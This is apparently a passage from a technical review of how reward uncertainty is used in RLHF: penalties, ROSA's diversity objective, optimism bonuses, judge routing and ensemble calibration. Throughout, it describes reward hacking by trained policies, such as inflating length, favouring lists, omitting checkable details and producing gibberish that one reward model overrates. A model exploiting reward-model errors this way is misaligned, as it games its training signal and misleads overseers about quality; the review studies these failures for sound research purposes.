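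If this view is right, a penalized policy under strong optimization will be more varied than an unpenalized one trained for the same number of steps, and the gap will widen as the unpenalized policy's hacking gets worse. This happens in the four-toast example at $\beta = 0.1$, and the PET experiment showed that a pessimistic reward can prevent severe hacking in practice, even without a KL penalty. The view doesn't imply that the penalized policy will be more varied than the starting model, or than an unpenalized policy stopped early at a well-chosen point. The penalty should also add little variety where hacking only puts a flattering opening on otherwise varied toasts, even under strong optimization.

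## The view that reward uncertainty should be used to create diversity

An uncertainty penalty makes a model give an answer less often when the answer's reward is uncertain. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat this uncertainty as a reason to give several different answers. If nobody knows whether the accountant's colleagues want a warm toast or a funny one, offering one of each is safer than offering two warm ones.

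They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions in three situations: when the reward model may be unreliable, when people may disagree about what a good answer is, and when a developer may want to keep a model flexible for later fine-tuning. The distribution could, for example, be an ensemble of five reward models, each with a probability of one fifth.

### Credit for the best answer under each reward function

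Their method is called ROSA, for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. One training update works as follows.

1. Sample a group of $n$ answers to the same prompt from the policy.
2. Score every answer under each of $m$ reward functions.
3. For each reward function, find the highest score in the group. An answer's credit is the amount by which that highest score would fall without it.
4. Average each answer's credits over the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and make answers with more credit more likely.

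The objective behind these steps is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{i} R(x, y_i)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution over reward functions.

Suppose one reward function gives 1 to warm toasts and 0 to everything else, another does the same for funny toasts, and each is equally likely to be right. The policy samples three warm toasts and one funny one. Under the first function, removing any one warm toast leaves the best score at 1, so none of them gets credit. Under the second, removing the funny toast lowers the best score from 1 to 0, so it gets a credit of 1, or 0.5 after weighting. Training then makes funny toasts more common. This is the opposite of the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues described, in which the most common solution received the most reinforcement. But ROSA can only reinforce what the policy samples. If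 the policy writes a funny toast once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain one.

Let $p$ be the share of warm toasts, with the rest funny. The average reward is $p/2 + (1-p)/2 = 1/2$ whatever $p$ is, so training on the average gives no reason to prefer one mixture to another. With groups of two, ROSA's objective is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[1-p^2\big] = \tfrac12 + p(1-p)$$

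The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the two toasts is warm, and the second is the chance that at least one is funny. The objective is 0.5 if the policy writes only one kind, and it peaks at 0.75 when $p$ is one half. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is the only optimum for any group size of two or more. If there are $m$ equally likely reward functions and each rewards a different single answer, the best policy gives each of those answers with probability $1/m$.

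The result requires several reward functions and groups of more than one answer. If there is only one reward function, always giving the answer it scores highest is optimal, however large the group. When each group has only one answer, the highest score in the group is that answer's own score, so ROSA reduces to averaging.

### What averaging and penalties would choose

Averaging and uncertainty penalties both reduce each answer to one number, so without a KL penalty the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the top score, a mixture of them scores no better than any one of them. The warm and funny toasts both have a mean reward of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so a variance penalty lowers their scores equally and leaves them tied.

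If the model can also write a bland toast that scores 0.6 under both functions, averaging picks it, since 0.6 beats 0.5. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ widens its lead to 0.6 against 0.375. ROSA with groups of two would produce warm toasts 40% of the time, funny ones 40% and bland ones 20%.

This variety lowers the average reward for someone who asks for a single toast, from 0.6 with the bland toast to 0.52 with ROSA's mixture. GX-Chen and colleagues say that their framework obtains diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That is true of the two-toast case, where both toasts have the same average reward, but it isn't true here. ROSA's objective is the value of a group of toasts to somebody who knows what they want and picks the best one. For a speaker who will read out whatever the model writes first, the bland toast is the rational choice. So diversity is a rational response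 to reward uncertainty if somebody can choose among the answers afterwards, but otherwise it needs a different justification.

When the reward functions have unequal probabilities $\alpha_1 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_m$, the best policy gives the top answers of the $k$ most probable functions, with probabilities

$$p_i = 1 - (k-1)\,\frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

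Here $k$ is the largest number for which $p_k$ is still positive. The next table applies the formula to three toasts.

| Toast | Probability that its reward function is right | Share with n = 2 | Share with n = 4 | Share with n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 60% | 67% | 51% | 41% |
| Funny | 30% | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Balance sheet | 10% | 0% | 11% | 24% |

With small groups, ROSA stops producing the balance-sheet toast, because the second toast in a pair is more useful as another attempt to satisfy one of the more likely tastes. Larger groups bring the toast back, but they can also slow learning, since a second good answer of the same kind cancels the credit for the first. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the group smaller than twice the number of reward functions.

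They also compare ROSA with the common method of multiplying an answer's reward by how much it differs from the rest of its group. Suppose a policy writes one good toast with probability $p$ and a worthless one otherwise. With groups of two, the expected score under this method is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half the toasts are worthless. ROSA's objective keeps rising as the good toast becomes more common. It credits an answer only for being the best under some reward function, not for being different.

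### Conflicting preferences and answer lengths

The first language-like experiment used a very small transformer that outputs integers. Each prompt had three integers and each answer had five. One reward function gave +1 if every integer in the answer had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if every one had the opposite parity, and 0 if the answer was mixed. The second reward function was the negative of the first.

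The two rewards cancel for every possible answer, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. Multiplying the reward by a diversity score didn't help, because the combined reward was zero. With ROSA, the model learned to give both kinds of unmixed answer, each about half the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues did not test an uncertainty penalty in this experiment, but its effect follows from the reward definitions. An unmixed answer has scores of +1 and −1, so its minimum is −1, and its mean minus half its variance is −0.5. A mixed answer scores 0 under both rules. A pessimistic learner would therefore prefer mixed answers, even though nobody asked for them. This is the clearest case in which penalizing disagreement produces bland answers, but it is extreme, since real raters seldom hold exactly opposite views about everything.

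The larger experiment fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. Each of four equally weighted reward functions gave 1 to a correct solution within its own length range and 0 to anything else. The ranges were up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, and 4,000 to 40,000. The policy sampled eight solutions per problem, and training kept a weak KL penalty of 0.001.

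Ordinary training produced solutions mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA's solutions covered all four length ranges, and ROSA was as likely as ordinary training to produce at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts. So the method can add variety to a real language model's solutions without making the model less accurate.

The variety was shallow, though. For one short exercise with complex numbers, the published examples are a solution of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one reaches the answer in the same two steps, then repeats them and adds several passages of general remarks about why imaginary numbers matter. The policy produced this extra text because the reward functions rewarded length. In both experiments, the researchers also wrote the reward functions themselves and knew which answers each one favoured, so the "uncertainty" was a way of specifying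 the variety they wanted. A developer who has only an ensemble trained on one set of comparisons has no such specification, and the ensemble's members may differ mainly because of noise.

### Rewarding uncertainty to gather labels

Optimism bonuses raise the reward of uncertain answers so that the policy will try them and people can label the results. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that the bonus is meant to overestimate rewards where uncertainty is high. If an estimate is too high, the new label corrects the reward model.

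*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds such a bonus to DPO. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label for the pair, and retrains on all the labels so far. One extra term in the training loss lowers the probability of the responses sampled from the reference policy. This shifts probability to other responses, which can be sampled and labeled in the next round.

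The argument for creating diversity deliberately is that ordinary sampling may never produce the answer worth labelling. Xie and colleagues prove that, even with only two answers to choose from, online DPO can fail to learn a near-optimal policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds if the reference policy rarely gives the better one. At $\beta = 0.01$ that is more than 130,000 rounds. XPO's guarantee does not have this exponential dependence on $\beta$.

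Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put optimism and pessimism into one formula. Their method, VPO, fits the reward model to the comparisons while also favouring reward models under which the best policy would do well, if new labels will arrive, or badly, if they won't. A single sign separates the two versions. In terms of the policy, the extra term is

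$$\pm\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is a fixed policy that the developer chooses. Training minimizes the loss, so the plus sign pushes the policy away from the responses of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and the minus sign pulls it toward them. Cen and colleagues suggest the reference policy or the preferred answers in the dataset as choices for $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ in the pessimistic version. Either choice makes pessimism a direct pull toward conventional output, since those are the two things that define a conventional output. This doesn't carry over to every pessimistic method. An ensemble penalty has no term of this kind and depends on where its members disagree.

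Exploration also lowers performance at first. In a simulated problem with ten options, optimistic VPO did slightly worse than a neutral learner over the first 100 rounds but better in the long run.

### Whether the bonuses made outputs more diverse

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that the exploration bonus, as earlier papers formulate it in theory, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under a KL penalty, so it adds no exploration. One way to see why is that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores raises the best policy's expected score without changing the policy or the fit to the comparisons. (VPO rules this out by requiring the scores of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$'s responses to average zero.) Under several other measures of distance from the reference policy, the same bonus favours responses that the reference policy already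 gives often. The practical versions of XPO and VPO avoid the problem through approximations.

Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that provably favours responses the reference policy seldom gives. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, over three rounds of labelling, using a separate reward model in place of human raters. With a KL penalty, the best variant raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0% for one model and from 73.1% to 75.0% for the other.

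The policies sampled more responses with a low probability under the reference policy, so their outputs were more novel in that sense, but diversity hardly changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 without a bonus and between 0.269 and 0.274 with one, and the share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.842 without a bonus and at most 0.845 with one. These figures pool the answers to all prompts, so they are weak evidence of how much the answers to any one prompt differed.

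The gain was much clearer on mathematics. Li and colleagues removed the training problems that a Qwen2.5-7B model could solve within two attempts and trained it on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The best bonus raised this from 57.8% to 65.8% on olympiad problems and from 23.2% to 29.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. This is good evidence that a bonus can recover rare correct answers when the labels are reliable.

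*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also supports this view. Its method gives a bonus for responses whose internal representations differ from one another, and again uses a checker. A model trained with reinforcement learning usually does worse than its starting model when both get many attempts, but the bonus eliminated that loss. Responses from the model trained with the bonus also appeared much more novel relative to the base model.

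The evidence is weaker for learned or human preferences. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, against 27.3% for the same training without a bonus. Xie and colleagues caution that repeated runs can differ by 3 or 4 points, and their main results include no measure of diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports more varied wording and meaning at comparable quality, but its bonus rewards unfamiliar token choices and does not use uncertainty about the reward.

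Most of these bonuses don't measure reward uncertainty. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the preference-tuning methods use the base model's likelihood as the bonus, which treats a rare answer as an uncertain one. Rewarding rarity should increase novelty, but it is still unclear whether reward uncertainty adds anything to that effect.

### Why optimism needs fresh labels

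In the example of the 102 toasts, the stock toast had 100 ratings and each of the others had one. An optimistic rule adds the margin of $3/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ ratings instead of subtracting it, so it starts with the toasts that have a single rating. If no new ratings arrive, it picks the one with the luckiest rating, which is a worthless toast about two times in three.

Each worthless toast drops out quickly as new ratings come in. After four ratings, its average is usually near 0 and its margin is 1.5, so the two add up to about 1.5, which is below the balance-sheet toast's true value of 2. A few hundred ratings would therefore be enough to find the toast that the cautious rule almost never picks. A language model can write far more than 100 kinds of worthless toast, so the method also relies on the reward model to generalize from each bad example to similar ones.

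If the reward model stays frozen, nothing corrects its overestimates, and the policy converges on them. This happened in the four-toast example, where the optimistic score of Hahami and colleagues made gibberish more common. Xie and colleagues similarly describe methods without new labels as limited to behaviour that the starting model and the preference data support well. The choice between a penalty and a bonus therefore depends largely on whether somebody will judge the new answers before the next round of training.

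### Asking a stronger judge

A developer who can't afford to label everything can label only the uncertain cases. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses directly. The model's uncertainty estimate is higher for pairs that differ more from its training data. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and uses R1's judgment in place of the reward model's score.

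The next table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks for reward models. In the middle columns, 42–44% of pairs were sent to the judge, chosen either by uncertainty or at random.

| Test | Reward model only | Most uncertain pairs to judge | Random pairs to judge | All pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, all | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
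| RM-Bench, code | 54.2 | 78.3 | 69.9 | 87.8 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.1 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 76.8 |

Selecting pairs for the judge by uncertainty clearly beats selecting them at random, though the benefit was smaller in reinforcement learning. The trained policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when it was trained without the judge. It won 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs were selected for the judge by uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were selected at random.

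For the balance-sheet toast, routing looks better than either a penalty or a bonus because the judge evaluates the toast on its merits, but the result depends heavily on the judge. One that favours stock toasts would mark it down, as the penalty does. Even when every pair went to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the chat portion of RM-Bench was only 76.8%, against 87.8% for code, and a toast is closer to chat. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the policy's outputs became more varied. They suggest also sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, which would add kinds of response that the preference data lacks. In their experiments, however, they used each verdict for only one training update and did not train the reward model on it.

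### When one reward function is wrong

ROSA gives credit to the best answer under each reward function, even a mistaken one. In the first toast example, five reward models each gave the stock toast about 2.5, and they gave the balance-sheet toast 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1. With groups of two and no KL penalty, a model trained with ROSA would write the balance-sheet toast 72% of the time and the stock toast 28%. A model trained on the average reward would always write the balance-sheet toast, and one trained with the variance penalty would always write the stock toast. ROSA's mix is a sensible compromise in this example.

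Suppose the policy can also write a gibberish toast that the first four models score at 0 and the fifth at 8. Its mean is 1.6, so averaging rejects it, as do the minimum and the variance penalty. Under ROSA, the policy would write it a third of the time, because one model rates it so far above everything else, and would stop writing the stock toast. Averaging is vulnerable to a single model that wildly overrates a response, and ROSA is even more vulnerable.

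Limiting each reward function to scores of 0 and 1 helps only up to a point. If four models in five reward the balance-sheet toast and one rewards gibberish, the formula for unequal weights gives gibberish a share of 20% with groups of two and 45% with groups of eight. Larger groups raise the share of minority errors as well as minority tastes, because nothing in the objective distinguishes the two.

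GX-Chen and colleagues reply that training on a single score builds that score's errors into the policy, whereas ROSA gives probability only to answers that are best under some plausible reward function. In a toy problem with six reward functions of unequal weight, ROSA's policy gave probability to the best answers under each of the six, while strong entropy regularization also spread probability over answers that were not best under any of them. They also found ROSA more robust than averaging or pessimistic ensembles when some of the judges in a mathematics task were wrong.

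That reply works if at least one of the reward functions is right and the wrong ones make different mistakes, so that no single mistake gets much weight. But reward models trained on the same comparisons may well make the same mistakes. The theorems also assume that the distribution over reward functions is given and that each function rewards exactly one answer. A developer has to estimate the distribution from an ensemble whose scores have no natural upper limit.

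Bonuses need a similar safeguard. *CDE* (2025), a method that rewards a reasoning model for answers to which it assigns low probability, caps the bonus relative to the original reward, because an unlimited bonus might encourage improbable text of low quality. Fresh labels protect better, since a rater who sees the gibberish toast once will mark it down. ROSA has no such step during training, so the user has to discard the gibberish, which is possible only if the model has offered several toasts.

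## Whether uncertainty estimates flag good unfamiliar answers

An uncertainty penalty can suppress the balance-sheet toast only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for it than for the conventional toasts it competes with. If five reward models all give it the same score, its variance is zero and it competes on its mean score, with no penalty. The next table shows how a high or low estimate affects each kind of answer.

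| Answer | High uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | It loses reward for no benefit | It keeps its score, as intended |
| Familiar and bad | Its score falls further | Its score is usually low already |
| Unfamiliar and good | The penalty suppresses it | It competes on its mean score |
| Unfamiliar and bad | The penalty stops a possible hack | The hack gets through if its mean is high |

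Critics of the penalty expect uncertainty to be high on good unfamiliar answers, and defenders expect it to be high on bad ones. Probably either both are right or both are wrong, because epistemic uncertainty measures how little the data determines a score, and until someone rates answers of a new kind, the data determines little about the good ones or the bad ones. An estimate that rose only on the bad ones would contain information about quality, which belongs in the mean score. So a penalty that catches new reward hacks will usually lower the scores of some good new answers too, and an uncertainty estimate that avoids this is likely to miss hacks.

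### Twenty-five reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that ensemble members share errors outside their training data. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same labelled data, with a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were helpful dialogue, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles accurately.

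On held-out pairs, the 25 models performed almost identically. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing among many candidates. When two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't.

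Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared errors, which made those errors harder to detect. On average, a reward model gave 2.88 to the summary it scored highest out of 64. Other models from the same pretraining run gave these summaries 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, would therefore detect less than half of the overestimate that different pretraining runs reveal (0.25 versus 0.53).

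The next table gives win rates for the best of 64 Reddit summaries against a summary from the starting model. A larger reward model was the judge.

| Reward | 220-million-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean − standard deviation | 70.3% | 87.2% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% |
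| Five pretraining seeds, mean − standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than penalizing disagreement, which added at most a point and sometimes subtracted half a point. The disagreement penalty had a larger but inconsistent effect in reinforcement learning for helpful dialogue. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, penalizing disagreement raised the judge's score from 0.04 to 0.24 for ensembles with one pretraining run, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for ensembles with five.

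Several reward hacks persisted even with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. When models were trained for helpfulness, about half of their answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. When models were trained to summarize news accurately, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer details that could be wrong.

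These runs optimized the ensemble's mean, so they don't directly test a disagreement penalty. But policies trained on individual members developed the same habits, so the members evidently rewarded them. Lists are a partial exception, because only three of the five members pushed the rate of lists to about 50%, and a penalty might have reduced it somewhat. Still, answers full of lists were unfamiliar relative to the preference data, and the reward models didn't disagree enough to prevent them.

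Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two responses are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where every model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction. They expect other estimates that don't measure distance from the data to have the same problem, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which disables random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble.

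### Why shared errors escape the penalty

Let $r_1, \dots, r_M$ be the scores that $M$ reward models give a response, $\bar r$ their average and $r^*$ the true reward. The members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1M\sum_m (r_m - r^*)^2 \;=\; \frac1M\sum_m (r_m - \bar r)^2 \;+\; (\bar r - r^*)^2$$

The first part is the ensemble's variance, which the penalty uses. The second is the error that remains after averaging, which the penalty does not measure. Suppose a gibberish toast has a true value of 0 and the five models score it at 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1. The variance is 0.004, so the penalty subtracts almost nothing from a score that is five points too high.

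Good novel answers can avoid the penalty in the same way. If all five models reward warmth and wit and ignore the accounting format, they will give the balance-sheet toast similar scores, so the penalty will be small. If they all score it too low, the error is in the mean score, and removing the penalty wouldn't correct it.

How much error the ensemble's variance misses depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. If each member's error has variance $\tau^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected variance within the ensemble is $(1-\rho)\tau^2$. With a typical error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.9, the true error variance is 4, but the expected variance within the ensemble is only 0.4. Adding members makes the estimate of that 0.4 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 4. A developer could multiply $\lambda$ by ten to compensate, but the penalty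 would then be ten times too large for responses on which the members' errors are independent.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies a similar split to models that predict text. It finds that disagreement between ensemble members shrinks slowly with size, by about 17–37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the model family. The error left after ensembling shrinks faster, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the total error. If reward models behave similarly, penalties on large ones will be smaller but will track error more closely.

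They also found that models disagree much less when they share most of their training before branching apart, and they say LoRA ensembles have this limitation. This is a problem for uncertainty penalties because developers favour LoRA ensembles, which need little compute. Such an ensemble may do little harm to novel answers, but partly because its members disagree too little to catch many hacks.

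### Disagreement about ordinary answers

Ensembles can also disagree about correct, ordinary answers. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten scoring heads on about 50,000 preference pairs and applied them to the preferred answers in four benchmark sets. The variance of the scores ranged from about 3 to 14. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalties would range from about 1.5 to 7 points. The heads also gave very different scores to a correct statement that Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster created Superman.

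Some of this variance doesn't reflect any disagreement about the answers. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt. Xu and colleagues, whose system sends uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, warn that an ensemble's members may therefore have settled on different constants. If one model scores two toasts at 0 and 1 and another scores them at 5 and 6, the models agree on which toast is better and by how much, but each toast's scores have a variance of 6.25.

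A variance penalty would lower both toasts' scores equally and leave their order unchanged. Taking the minimum would always use the first model's score, so the ensemble would act as a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Banerjee and colleagues checked whether the ten models' scores differed only by a constant. They subtracted each model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one, which cancels any constant. This difference also varied substantially across the models, and they conclude that the models had learned different preferences. But the models share one frozen network and differ only in a final linear layer. Fitting such a layer has essentially one best solution, so layers trained to the end would be nearly identical. These were trained for half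 a pass through the data, and part of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights.

An ensemble like this could penalize familiar answers because of noise and still miss the errors that every head inherits from the frozen network. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test whether the variance was higher for wrong answers or for unusual ones.

### Whether uncertainty predicts error

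Xu and colleagues did test whether uncertainty flags wrong answers. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, their reward model's accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose, with p-values below $10^{-29}$. These p-values don't measure the strength of the relation, but the judge's corrections give a rough idea of it. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge brought 69% of the gain from sending them all. The flagged pairs therefore contained about 1.6 times as many correctable errors as a random selection of the same size would, and stricter thresholds give similar ratios. Uncertainty is thus useful for deciding which pairs to check, but many errors remain among the pairs with low uncertainty.

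The estimate worked worst where style misled the reward model. RM-Bench sorts its pairs into easy, normal and hard, with style favouring the better answer in easy pairs and the worse answer in hard ones. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to the judge captured 94% of the available gain on the easy pairs but 60% on the hard ones. On the hard pairs, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. A reward model that consistently prefers attractive formatting makes confident mistakes, and a policy can exploit that preference without triggering a penalty.

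Other ways of estimating uncertainty have no clear advantage. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of small scoring networks, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian final layer. It counts a prediction as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two responses don't overlap. No method was consistently best, and the reward model's size and initialization generally mattered more than the method. As reward models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing benefit of size to overconfidence in the larger models.

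The predictions were fairly well calibrated. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, responses it gives a 70% chance of winning a pairwise comparison win 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was mostly below 10 percentage points. However, this is an average over a benchmark, where unusual answers may be too few to affect it.

A calibrated model can also be uninformative. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each word's overall frequency. Similarly, suppose unusual toasts beat stock ones 20% of the time. A reward model that gives every unusual toast a 20% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the balance-sheet toast from nonsense.

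Training labels are one source of poor calibration. The usual label is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer a response. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the percentages as labels and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. AI raters make this easier because developers can ask them for a confidence score. In a related comparison, Fang and colleagues found that training on all-or-nothing labels moderately improved accuracy but tended to worsen calibration.

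### Rare correct solutions

Mathematics is useful for studying good unfamiliar answers because a solution can be correct even if few people would think of it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares the scores of process reward models with the true chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer. The scores were consistently too high, especially for weaker language models, and very few were too low.

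This supports the usual argument for lowering uncertain scores. But the comparison pools ordinary and unusual methods, so it doesn't show how often the reward model had already scored a rare solution correctly, in which case a penalty would only do harm.

Existing calibration methods did poorly on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which lay outside the training distribution. The paper's method, which fine-tunes the reward model, brought the average error close to zero on different datasets. Correcting the estimate has an advantage over subtracting a penalty, because a solution that deserves a high score can keep it.

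### Whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar answers

Yang and colleagues found that the uncertainty penalties from their Bayesian reward model grew as best-of-n sampling considered more responses, up to 12,500 per prompt. They take this as a sign that the uncertainty estimate rises away from the training data, as intended. But all of these responses came from the same starting model. Drawing more of them produces more extreme scores, and a response with an extreme score needn't be unusual in any way a reader would notice.

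Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less on how to rank the policy's outputs as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found more disagreement on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. Disagreement therefore tends to rise on less familiar material, though it doesn't reveal errors that all the models share.

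Xu and colleagues measure distance from the training data more directly. Their uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + c\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

where $\phi$ represents the prompt and the two responses, $c$ is a constant, and $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs cover well. Apart from the added 1, this is the same kind of formula as the margin in the linear theory of offline learning. The average of $u$ was consistently higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the reward model's own dataset. Those benchmarks contain different prompts as well as different answers, so the estimate reacts to unfamiliar tasks. It may react less to an unusual toast when the training data is full of ordinary toasts.

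Their reward model also divides one response's predicted lead over the other by the uncertainty $u$. If the balance-sheet toast leads by 0.5 and $u$ is 1.45, a level that only about 2% of pairs exceeded, the lead shrinks to 0.34. Dividing can shrink the novel toast's lead but can't reverse it, whereas subtracting a penalty can. A KL penalty might still outweigh the smaller lead.

### Matters of taste

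A merciless roast that divides the guests and a balance-sheet toast that nobody has rated can look identical to a reward model that reports only total uncertainty. Suppose four reward models each predict the chance that a rater will prefer a given toast to the stock one. For the roast, all four predict 50%. For the balance sheet, two predict 95% and two predict 5%. The average is 50% in both cases. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to divide the variance of the rater's choice $Y$:

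$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the choice of reward model. The first term measures disagreement between the models, and the second measures the randomness that remains within each one. Both toasts have a total variance of 0.25. All of the roast's variance comes from randomness within the models, while about 0.20 of the balance sheet's comes from disagreement between them.

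A penalty on the first term would affect only the balance sheet. A penalty on the total would lower both toasts' scores equally and add the push toward blandness described earlier, which more data doesn't remove. Methods that treat a small gap between two scores as uncertainty have the same problem.

Training a reward model to output a separate variance doesn't necessarily solve this. Fang and colleagues found in experiments that a variance learned from comparisons alone stayed strongly correlated with the reward. Subtracting it would mainly stretch or compress the scale of the scores.

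Banerjee and colleagues penalized contested taste by design. They told the language models that supplied their score ranges to represent a diverse population judging each text's aesthetic value, and to widen the range if people would disagree strongly. Since the variance of the range multiplies the KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - k}{\sigma^2(y)} - 1\right)$$

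where $r$ is the middle of the range, $\sigma^2$ its variance, and $k$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy writes a bland toast and a roast equally often. The judge rates the bland toast at 55–65 and the roast at 40–100. The roast has the higher midpoint, 70 against 60, but its share falls from 50% to 20%. An ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 would raise it to more than 99%.

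Such caution makes sense for a toast that must suit a whole room, because half the guests might be offended, but less so when a user who knows the audience asks for a roast. In either case, setting the penalty involves deciding whom to please.

### Novelty, error or neither

An uncertainty estimate tracks novelty best when it measures distance from the training pairs and the reward model's representation captures what is new about an answer. A penalty based on that estimate then suppresses unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad, as critics fear. The estimate tracks error when the reward model's mistakes come from sparse data and the ensemble's members make different mistakes, which is more likely if they were pretrained separately. Both sets of conditions can hold at once, but novelty and error don't always occur together, since an unfamiliar answer can be easy to score and a wrong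 one can be written in a familiar style.

When all the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, the uncertainty estimate tracks neither unfamiliarity nor scoring error, and the penalty does not protect against hacks that exploit the bias. Arbitrary constants in the reward scores, unfinished training and disagreement among raters can also produce high variance on answers that are neither unfamiliar nor wrongly scored. A penalty based on that variance might make outputs blander without preventing any reward hacking.

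A developer could test whether uncertainty estimates flag good unusual answers by asking people to rate a few hundred unusual answers, then comparing the ensemble's variance on the good ones, the bad ones and ordinary answers. If the variance is higher on both kinds of unusual answer, the penalty involves a trade-off, because it discourages the good ones along with the bad. If the variance is no higher on either kind, the penalty is probably not making the model conventional.

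## Direct measurements of diversity under uncertainty penalties

The most direct way to test whether an uncertainty penalty makes a language model conventional is to train the model with and without the penalty and compare the outputs. Several papers on penalties trained both versions, but they mostly compared the quality of the answers rather than their variety. Their results give some support to the claim that penalized policies stay closer to familiar text, but much less evidence on whether answers become more alike or whether good rare ones disappear.

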